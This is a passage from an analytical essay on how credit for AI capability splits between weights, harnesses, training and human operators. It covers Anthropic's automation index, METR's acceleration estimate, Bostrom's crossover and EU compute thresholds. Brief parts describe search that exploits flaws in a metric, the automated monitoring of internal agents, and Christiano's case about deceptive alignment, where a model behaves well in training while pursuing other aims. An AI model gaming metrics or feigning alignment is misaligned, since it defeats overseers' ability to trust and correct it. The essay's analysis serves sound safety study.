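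Whether an ability counts as new also depends on the number of attempts allowed. If the chance of success per attempt rose from one in a thousand to one in two, the change would look like a new ability in a test with ten attempts but would hardly show in one with several thousand. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a solution, but argue that a few hundred or a thousand attempts is a realistic limit.

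The training algorithm helps explain why the limit is hard to pass. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in a group fails, because it rewards each attempt relative to the others in the group. Yue and colleagues used groups of eight. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, more than 99 per cent of groups that size contain no success, so the model rarely learns from the problems that would extend its abilities.

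Cai and colleagues used a teacher to get past the limit that Yue and colleagues found. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The limit is therefore not fixed, but some of the credit for raising it belongs to the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that copying a stronger model's reasoning extends what a model can solve.

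Cai and colleagues also cite research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve. This challenges the claim more directly, because the extra ability would come from the training itself. Yue and colleagues do not rule this out. Their longest reported run was 450 steps, and increasing the group size from 8 to 32 slightly improved the trained model's results at large $k$, though the base model still overtook it.

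Go is the clearest case in which training did more than make existing solutions easier to find. No feasible number of samples from AlphaGo Zero's untrained network would have produced its final play, which took many rounds of search and training. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is harder because there are far more possible responses, and those that differ greatly from what the base model would write are usually nonsense. The claim that training only moves search into the weights may therefore hold for one round of training but fail over many, if each round finds solutions that the previous one couldn't.

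### Weak proposals and weak verifiers

Contributors to AI safety forums have argued over whether a harness can make up for weights that rarely produce a good idea. The sceptics hold that a harness can draw out only what a model can already do, unless it uses an absurd amount of computation. They accept that step-by-step reasoning and relevant documents help, but regard each as a one-time gain. They say the hard part of research is thinking of a hypothesis worth testing and interpreting the result, and that no harness will fix a model that does these things badly.

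Their opponents think that most research combines existing ideas, often in ways that look obvious afterwards. A model that can search the whole literature and make thousands of attempts might compensate for poor judgement, at least where experiments are quick and the results easy to score. AISafety.info takes a position between the two. It says that a simple harness captures most of the value in most applications, that specialised harnesses can produce impressive results in narrow areas such as cap sets, and that nobody knows the limits.

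The cost of each try explains much of this disagreement. If one idea in a million is good, finding one takes a million tries on average. That many tries cost $10,000 at a cent each, which is cheap for a mathematical discovery, but a billion dollars if each try is a $1,000 laboratory experiment.

A harness can reduce the number of tries if the evaluator recognises partial progress. Suppose a solution needs five ideas, and the model has one chance in a hundred of producing each. Getting all five at once takes ten billion tries on average. If the evaluator can confirm each idea before the model looks for the next, the average is 500. FunSearch needs a graded score for this reason. Its success therefore gives little support to the optimists' case in fields where nobody can tell a half-right idea from a wrong one.

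An imperfect verifier makes weak proposals much more costly. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also accepts one wrong answer in a thousand:

| Chance that a try is correct | Average tries to find a correct answer | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, the system would accept an answer after about a thousand tries, and that answer would almost certainly be wrong. More sampling wouldn't help, because wrong answers pass the verifier a thousand times as often as correct ones. Better weights or a stricter verifier would help. Greenblatt's verifier could also accept wrong answers, since a program can reproduce three demonstration pairs and still fail on the test grid.

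These figures assume that the verifier's mistakes are random, but a search that learns from the verifier's scores may come to favour answers that it wrongly scores highly. AISafety.info warns that harnesses that use more computation can do worse because they exploit the gap between the metric and what people want. Using the model as its own verifier may not solve the problem. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) treats proposing actions and evaluating them as separate roles, but a language model can fill both. If the same weights do so, a mistake that makes a bad idea seem worth proposing may also make it seem worth accepting.

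Training on an imperfect verifier builds the verifier's mistakes into the weights. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the reward depended only on the final answer, so a response that reached the right answer by luck through faulty reasoning received the same reward as a valid solution. If a harness accepts such a response, the error is limited to one task, but rewarding it in training makes the same reasoning more likely in later tasks, including those without a verifier.

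## Human direction in research done with AI

People had to write an evaluator before FunSearch could start, but the software then scored millions of programs without them. Most research has no such evaluator, so until the project ends, people have to decide which questions are worth asking, notice when an approach has failed and judge whether the results are any good.

The simplest measure of a person's contribution is the share of steps they perform, such as lines of code written or experiments started. Two other measures are the share of decisions they make and how much worse the result would be, or how much longer it would take, without them. The last of these applies the removal rule to the operator.

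Suppose a researcher and an AI system carry out a project of 100 steps, and the system performs 95 of them. The project involves ten real decisions, such as which data to use or when to abandon a method, and the researcher makes six. Projects of this kind produce a usable result 40 per cent of the time, but only 5 per cent of the time if nobody directs the system. The researcher has contributed 5 per cent of the steps, 60 per cent of the decisions and 35 of the 40 percentage points of success. If the researcher could have reached the same result alone in five times as long, removing the system would make the project slower but no less likely to succeed.

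Counting the decisions people make can overstate or understate how much they direct the research. A manager who approves every proposal has formally made every decision, but a program that approved everything automatically would have had the same effect. A researcher who overrules the system only once in a month may have saved the whole project by doing so.

Ordinary work records don't show how the same task would have gone without the operator or with a different one. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Comparing their results with those of experts would apply the replacement rule to operators. But people choose their own tasks, and experts may choose harder ones, so simply comparing success rates could understate what expertise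 adds.

### Choosing the problem

A researcher may supply much of the optimisation by choosing the problem, even if that takes only one sentence. Suppose a field has 1,024 plausible research questions, and only one would lead to a publishable result in the time available. A researcher who picks that question supplies 10 bits of optimisation relative to random choice. If an AI system then finds an answer that only one random attempt in 1,024 would match, it also supplies 10 bits. Each has contributed half of the optimisation, although the system may have written thousands of lines of code and the researcher only one sentence.

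The researcher's share of the credit depends on what the system would have done alone. If it would have picked the good question one time in four, the researcher's choice adds only 2 bits.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar difference between junior and senior employees. New staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified. With experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. That figure measures a share of the steps and doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

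OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of its researchers' coding agents into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output in every phase grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a decision is usually much shorter than the program that carries it out. OpenAI's separate statement that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence of who does the planning.

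### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
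| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5, autonomous | Everything, including identifying the problem and deploying the solution | Nothing |

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

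Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Models can read far more records than a panel of employees could. But they might be too generous to Claude, and written records probably omit some of the conversations where people decided what to do.

The boundary between the levels also makes the trend hard to interpret. Suppose Claude's share of the steps in a typical task rose from 45 to 55 per cent and people needed to direct it slightly less. Many tasks might then move from "collaborates" to "leads" within a few months, although the change would save people little work on each. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is good evidence that people were delegating more, but it does not show that Claude had become 26 times as useful.

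A human supervisor may also see very little of the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. According to Mint, software screened every action, and a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reached a person each week. Without the people who read those cases, research output would be the same in most weeks, so they would get almost no credit in an average over ordinary weeks. Their contribution would show up only if one of the 50 cases was a real emergency.

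### From a share of the work to a speed-up

In August, when Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research, the company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) takes this from the company's Risk Report, in which Anthropic also said that AI had made the research significantly faster. In July, Anthropic had concluded in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI. Simple arithmetic shows how these statements can be consistent with the automation figures.

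Take a project that used to need 100 hours of work. AI now does 80 hours' worth of it ten times faster, and people do the remaining 20 as before:

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Other human work | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewing the AI's work | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total hours | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

In general, if AI takes over a fraction $p$ of the work and does it $s$ times faster, and review costs a fraction $r$ of the original time, the speed-up is

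$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s + r}$$

Without the review term, this is Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing about speeding up one part of a process. The part that isn't sped up soon dominates the total time. In the example, an infinitely fast AI would give a speed-up of only 2, because people would still spend 20 hours on their own work and 30 on review. Running the AI in parallel with the people wouldn't reduce the total below those 50 hours either.

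The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and that the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. The Decoder adds that Anthropic believed an eightfold rise in code output overstated the gain in productivity.

The same arithmetic works for the index. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Suppose instead that Claude did the part it led ten times as fast and made the 64 per cent at the "collaborates" level 1.5 times as fast. The original 100 hours would become $2.6 + 42.7 + 10 = 55.3$, for a speed-up of 1.8. These speeds are invented, and the calculation assumes that the index measures shares of the original working time. Still, it shows that Claude could lead 26 per cent of the work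 while making research less than twice as fast, and that nearly half of the time saved could come from work Claude doesn't lead.

Experiments are limited by computing hardware as well as hours of labour, and OpenAI expects hardware to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI rose during 2026 as researchers used its coding agents more, but the company's supply of computation also grew, so the correlation doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

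### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR, the nonprofit that made the time-horizon measurements, has since produced the most thorough outside estimate. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace.

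The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 with other companies' models included.

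AI may be responsible for only part of a doubling in pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, which alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Attributing 80 per cent of the logarithm of 1.9 to AI gives nearly the same answer, $1.9^{0.8} \approx 1.7$.

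This is still below two, but it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's statement in August because the baselines differ. METR's baseline is the company's pace before October 2025, when employees were already using AI, whereas Anthropic's is research done without AI. If AI had already made research 1.2 times as fast by 2025, METR's estimate would imply that by October 2026 AI had roughly doubled the pace compared with research done without AI.

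The 80 per cent also depends on the rule used to assign credit, because AI and the other causes may interact. Suppose the other causes alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.1, AI alone would have raised it to 1.5, and together they raised it to 1.9. The addition rule credits AI with 0.5 of the total increase of 0.9, or 56 per cent. The removal rule credits it with 0.8, or 89 per cent, and the Shapley value gives 72 per cent. The removal figure is the relevant one for estimating what would happen if Anthropic's researchers lost access to Claude.

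Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Under Amdahl's law, for example, if 52 per cent of the work were done 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole would be only 1.9 times as fast. In a separate report on surveys of AI use, METR (2026) cites evidence that people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

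Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". The index could also exaggerate the improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to verify and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

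Anthropic's July models have become harder to classify as a result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold also appears to have been crossed. She was describing the situation METR found in the autumn, so her view doesn't contradict Anthropic's July verdict on Opus 5.

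### What happens when people step back

None of these estimates measures what the AI systems could do without the researchers. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents supplied about three-quarters of the combined working time. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

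The share of successful tasks that included an intervention is only an upper limit on the share that would have failed without help. If 55 of 100 successful tasks included an intervention, the number that would otherwise have failed could be anywhere from none to 55. Some interventions may have corrected a serious mistake, while others may have saved a few minutes or changed the request. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Every task, including those without an intervention, began with a person's request.

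Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to removing the researcher once the question had been chosen. They took two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published. The researchers who wrote them stated their central research questions without hinting at promising approaches. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate hardware budget to answer each question and write a paper. The same researchers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

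The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, give the agents another day and ask for clearer writing. Measured by the number of steps, the people contributed almost nothing, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

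Much of what went wrong was poor direction of the research. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats, and they seem to have treated fatal and minor criticisms as about equally important.

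A supervisor might therefore have improved the papers a great deal with a few short instructions, such as to drop the hand-picked data and start again. Kirgis and colleagues didn't run a version in which the authors directed the agents, so nobody knows how much this would have narrowed the gap. The authors also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although the researchers say the quality was too poor for this to have changed the verdict.

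The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and found nearly all the same failures, so the first harness is less likely to explain them. But two research questions are a very small sample, and both models were older than the unreleased ones in METR's assessment. METR's doubling also applies to well-defined tasks, while Kirgis and colleagues chose questions for which nobody could write a scoring program. They acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development needs such open-ended research. If most of that development consists of improving a known metric, agents that fail at original papers could still speed it up considerably.

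### Bostrom's crossover

The division of credit between people and AI becomes important in theories of how AI might improve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defined the *crossover* as the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions and no longer from the work that others do on it. He described the rate of improvement as

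$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the optimisation power that anyone applies to improving it, and $R$ is its *recalcitrance*, or how strongly it resists improvement. $O$ is the sum of what outsiders contribute and what the system contributes. As the system improves, its own contribution grows, which can make the next improvement come sooner.

If the system's and the outsiders' contributions add, they are equal at the crossover, when progress is twice as fast as the outsiders would manage alone at the same recalcitrance. The feedback starts as soon as the system contributes anything and strengthens gradually, so nothing sudden happens at the crossover.

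The sum fails when people and AI need each other. Suppose people alone would make 1 unit of progress in a year, and people with AI make 1.9. AI alone would make none, which is a rough approximation for a company where no measured work is fully autonomous. The credit then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Credit to AI | Credit to people |
|---|---|---|
| People first, then AI | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| AI first, then people | 0 | 1.9 |
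| Shapley value | 0.45 | 1.45 |

Under the first rule, the crossover is close, and it arrives when AI doubles the pace. Under the Shapley value, it may be a long way off. For two parts, the difference between their Shapley values is always the difference between what each achieves alone:

$$\phi_{\text{AI}} - \phi_{\text{people}} = v(\{\text{AI}\}) - v(\{\text{people}\})$$

Under the Shapley value, AI therefore gets the larger share only if it would progress faster alone than people would alone. If AI tripled the pace of research but could do nothing unaided, it would get two-thirds of the credit under the first rule and one-third under the Shapley value. Counting only lines of merged code, Anthropic passed the crossover some time ago.

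The people-first rule seems best for predicting speed, since it measures how much AI has accelerated research. But judging whether people could still stop the process requires knowing how much progress would continue without them. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. That conclusion is only about AI working alone, so it could remain true even if a company doubled its pace several times over.

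The comparison also depends on what counts as "the system". When Claude helps Anthropic train a new model, Claude's own weights stay fixed while the new model's weights improve. This is self-improvement only if successive models count as one system. If the system also includes the harnesses and monitoring software that employees wrote, some of the employees' past work counts as the system's contribution rather than outsiders', and the crossover comes earlier even though the research hasn't changed.

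### The enzyme dispute

Scientific discoveries raise a similar question about work people did before the AI system became involved. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reported that a group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

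Both accounts could be true, because Claude could have made a real contribution by building on the group's findings. Measuring that contribution would require knowing what the group would have found without Claude. If the group was three months from the same conclusion, Claude saved three months, but it may have saved much more if the group had been stuck for years. The group's contribution would be easier to test. Researchers could give the same model the same task without the findings and see how far it got, though they would have to use weights trained before anyone published the result.

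Counting prompts or hours of supervision during Claude's part of the work would leave out those four years. A fair account of the operator's contribution has to include what people put into the context, even if they did nothing after the model started.

### What a control group identifies

A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison between people working with and without language models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with access to language models or with only the internet. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a procedure for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

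Four people in the language-model group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few completions, the trial was unlikely to detect any but a very large difference in full completion. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A pooled analysis estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped somewhat, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a modest harm.

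Random assignment makes the two groups similar, on average, in skill and motivation, so a difference in their results can be credited to access to the models. The comparison follows the replacement rule, with the internet as the baseline. It measures what the models of mid-2025 added for novices who decided for themselves what to ask and whether to trust the answers. A more skilled operator might have got more from the same weights or needed them less.

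The trial can't show how much the participants contributed, even with a larger sample, because every attempt involved a person. To measure the contribution of human direction, researchers would have to vary it as well as the AI. They could randomly assign similar projects to experts alone, an AI system alone, and experts directing the system, which would supply all the values needed to apply the credit rules. In a laboratory, where someone has to do the physical work, the AI-only group could include a technician who follows the system's instructions and makes no choices.

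## How the choice of credited part changes risk conclusions

Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI system, directed by a security expert, can break into 40 per cent of a set of simulated company networks. With a bare harness the success rate falls to 5 per cent, and with a novice in place of the expert it falls to 10 per cent. Someone who credits the weights will worry about the weights being stolen. Someone who credits the harness will worry that outsiders will build a better one after release. Crediting the training process leads to rules about large training runs. Someone who credits the operator will worry more about criminals using the system than about what it might do unprompted.

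### What each inference assumes

| Part credited | Main concern | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Theft or open release | Whoever gets the weights can supply everything else |
| Harness | Gains after release | Outsiders can build the harness and still use the weights |
| Training process | Large training runs | More training computation means more capability |
| Operator | Deliberate misuse | The harm requires a skilled person who intends it |

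A thief who takes only the weights has to replace the rest of the system. For general technical work, replacing the harness may be easy, since METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in the simple ReAct harness as in Claude Code. But stealing Codey, the model in FunSearch, would have gained a thief little, because other code models worked nearly as well and the thief would still have needed an evaluator.

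Testing weights in a bare harness can also hide what they could do in a better one, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on the ARC-AGI-3 game TR87. A developer can't recall weights after an open release, so the risk depends on the best harness anyone will build while the weights remain useful. That harness may be much better than the one the developer tested with.

Building a better harness usually costs far less than training a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a finished model, including tools, prompts, harnesses and small amounts of further training. The extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original run, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. The paper estimates that the computing for GPT-4's training cost about $50 million, so 0.01 per cent would be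 $5,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a leading model. But if outsiders can use the weights only through the developer's service, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access when a dangerous harness appears.

Crediting the operator is reassuring only if the operator's skill is hard to copy. In the network example, replacing the expert with a novice lowers performance by 30 percentage points. But if the expert writes down the method and somebody adds it to the system's prompt, every later novice may recover much of that loss. The expert's contribution has then become part of the harness. Another model could also write the instructions, as GPT-5.6 did when it wrote game manuals for other models. A large human contribution also doesn't prove that the human intended harm, since an operator can skilfully direct a system towards a goal without foreseeing the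 damage.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare improvements measured on different benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues converted them into training computation. Their *compute-equivalent gain* is how many times more computation a developer would need to get the same improvement from training alone. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained as efficiently as possible with computation $C$, without the enhancement.
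2. Measure its performance $p^*$ with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the computation $C'$ that would produce $p^*$ without the enhancement.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

If a harness raises a model's score from 40 to 55 per cent, and only a model with five times the training computation would reach 55 per cent without it, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They usually calculated a lower bound from published results, by finding a smaller model with the enhancement that beat a larger one without it. Some of their estimates were:

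| Enhancement | Type of benchmark | Gain | Extra training, share of original | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Same |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Mathematics | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, an agent with tree search | Programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |

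The LATS estimate comes from a test in which GPT-3.5 with the tree search outperformed GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training computation for either model, so Davidson and colleagues used common estimates of $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations for GPT-3.5 and $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4.

A gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't mean that the harness is as useful overall as five times the training, because more training tends to improve nearly everything, while a tool like a calculator improves arithmetic. Extrapolation can also give absurd results, such as an estimated gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues said that some figures from that calculation seemed implausibly high.

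The gain may also change with model size. Step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly separates advances in training algorithms whose benefit depends on scale from those, such as layer normalisation, that help small and large networks alike. No one knows how well different enhancements combine. Two enhancements that each give a fivefold gain might give 25-fold together, or still only fivefold if they correct the same mistakes. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* calls for experiments on this question, and for testing dangerous capabilities directly instead of relying on an ill-defined average task.

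### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act credits the training process. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps (European Commission guidelines, 2025). The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

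Suppose a developer trains a model with $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and a harness gives it a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On the tasks where that gain applies, the system performs like a model trained with $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the legal threshold. But the harness added nothing to the training computation, so the legal figure is still $3 \times 10^{24}$ and the presumption doesn't apply.

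The Act also distinguishes a model from an AI system built with it, and the systemic-risk duties fall on the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which would be $10^{24}$ operations in the example. Teaching the model to use tools, at 0.1 per cent of the original computation, would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than a three-hundredth of that threshold. The company could therefore greatly change what the model can do without taking on those duties.

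Whether this is a gap in the law depends on what the threshold is meant to identify. The Act is concerned with models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is a relative standard. If the most advanced models also run in good harnesses, the smaller model will probably still trail them, and leaving it below the threshold is reasonable. The fivefold gain lets it match them only if they are tested without similar help. But many dangers don't depend on rank. A system that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if a better system exists.

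The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the presumption's threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and providers of models above the threshold can argue that their models don't belong in the category. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that it can add benchmarks or other indicators. These powers could cover a small model with an unusually good harness, but only if someone first notices what the combination can do.

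*Elicitation*, the effort spent on getting the best performance from fixed weights, matters more once a model has been classified as posing systemic risk. Providers of such models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial tests. Under the Code of Practice, which providers can follow to demonstrate compliance, they should also test a model with tools and harnesses that match its expected use. A provider whose model is below the threshold doesn't have these duties unless the Commission designates the model, so the tests most likely to reveal a large harness gain may never be run. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

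The guidelines do count some computation from outside the final training run. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the total for a smaller model distilled from a larger one, or trained on its outputs, must include the larger model's training computation. This is sensible, since the smaller model may have needed little computation of its own only because the larger model's training used a lot. Stockfish deserves some of the credit for the chess transformer that learned from its evaluations for the same reason.

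Training computation could become a worse guide to capability even without harnesses. In a working paper described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that the returns to additional computation will shrink and that models with modest budgets will approach the best ones. If they are right, two models on opposite sides of a computation threshold may differ little in what they can do. Their conclusion comes from a mathematical model of future progress, so it is a reason to keep reviewing the threshold more than evidence that it has already failed.

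### Forecasts for coding ability

How much risk a forecast implies can also depend on the harness the forecaster has in mind. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults, under low and high elicitation. They first fitted a straight line from a model's release date $x$ to its Elo rating $z$ on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score $y$:

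$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ez+f)}}$$

Here $c$, $d$, $f$ and the $e$ that multiplies $z$ are fitted constants. The $e$ raised to a power is Euler's number. The curve keeps the predicted score between 0 and 100 per cent.

For the low-elicitation forecast, the researchers ran 17 models in one simple harness with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The harness allowed at most 50 messages and two million tokens per task. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added scores from public leaderboards, where harnesses often used more computation or instructions written for the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the tasks in the simple harness and 62.2 per cent in the best public one.

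| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Forecast date for reaching 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |

The 95 per cent interval for the March 2026 date ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The paper's list of contributions gives slightly different scores for early 2026, 55 and 85 per cent. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55 and 66 per cent. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because far fewer people had tried to get good scores on Cybench.

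For at least one leading model, the gap was about 7 points rather than the forecast 33. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, somewhat below the high forecast. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, where models run in a simple command-line harness, Opus 4.5 scored about 74 per cent, some 20 points above the low forecast. Scores in other simple harnesses were lower. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 55 per cent of a sample of the tasks in a minimal harness limited to 50 steps. "Low elicitation" therefore covers quite different conditions, and one result isn't enough to judge the forecast's accuracy.

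The gap is most likely smaller because developers trained newer models to use tools and keep working through long tasks, which put into the weights some of what an elaborate harness used to supply. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that training models to reason at length might make their forecasts too low. For Opus 4.5, the low forecast was too low, but the high one was not.

A developer can allow for future harness gains by applying protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, which Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. The forecasts show why the size of the buffer is hard to choose. Suppose the danger level is a score of 80 per cent on some test. Protections should begin at 47 per cent if better elicitation could add 33 points, but could wait until 73 per cent if it could add only 7. A developer who assumes the smaller figure because harness gains have shrunk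 for coding could be badly wrong about a field where models have had less training and nobody has yet built a good harness.

### Legible harnesses and weaker weights

Two systems with the same score may carry different risks if one depends on its harness and the other on its weights. Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that, at a fixed level of capability, relying more on language model agents and less on larger models improves safety, which would make the first system safer. He was discussing agents made from models that each handle a task people can understand and pass the results along in a form people can read.

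His main reason was that a better harness lets weaker weights reach the same level. One danger he had in mind was *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. He thought this became more likely as developers trained more complex models end to end, optimising the whole process for its final result. Splitting the work into readable steps also gives people more chances to see what the system is doing and intervene. And if the system chooses each step because a person would approve of it, nobody has to specify a measurable final goal that it could satisfy in an unwanted way.

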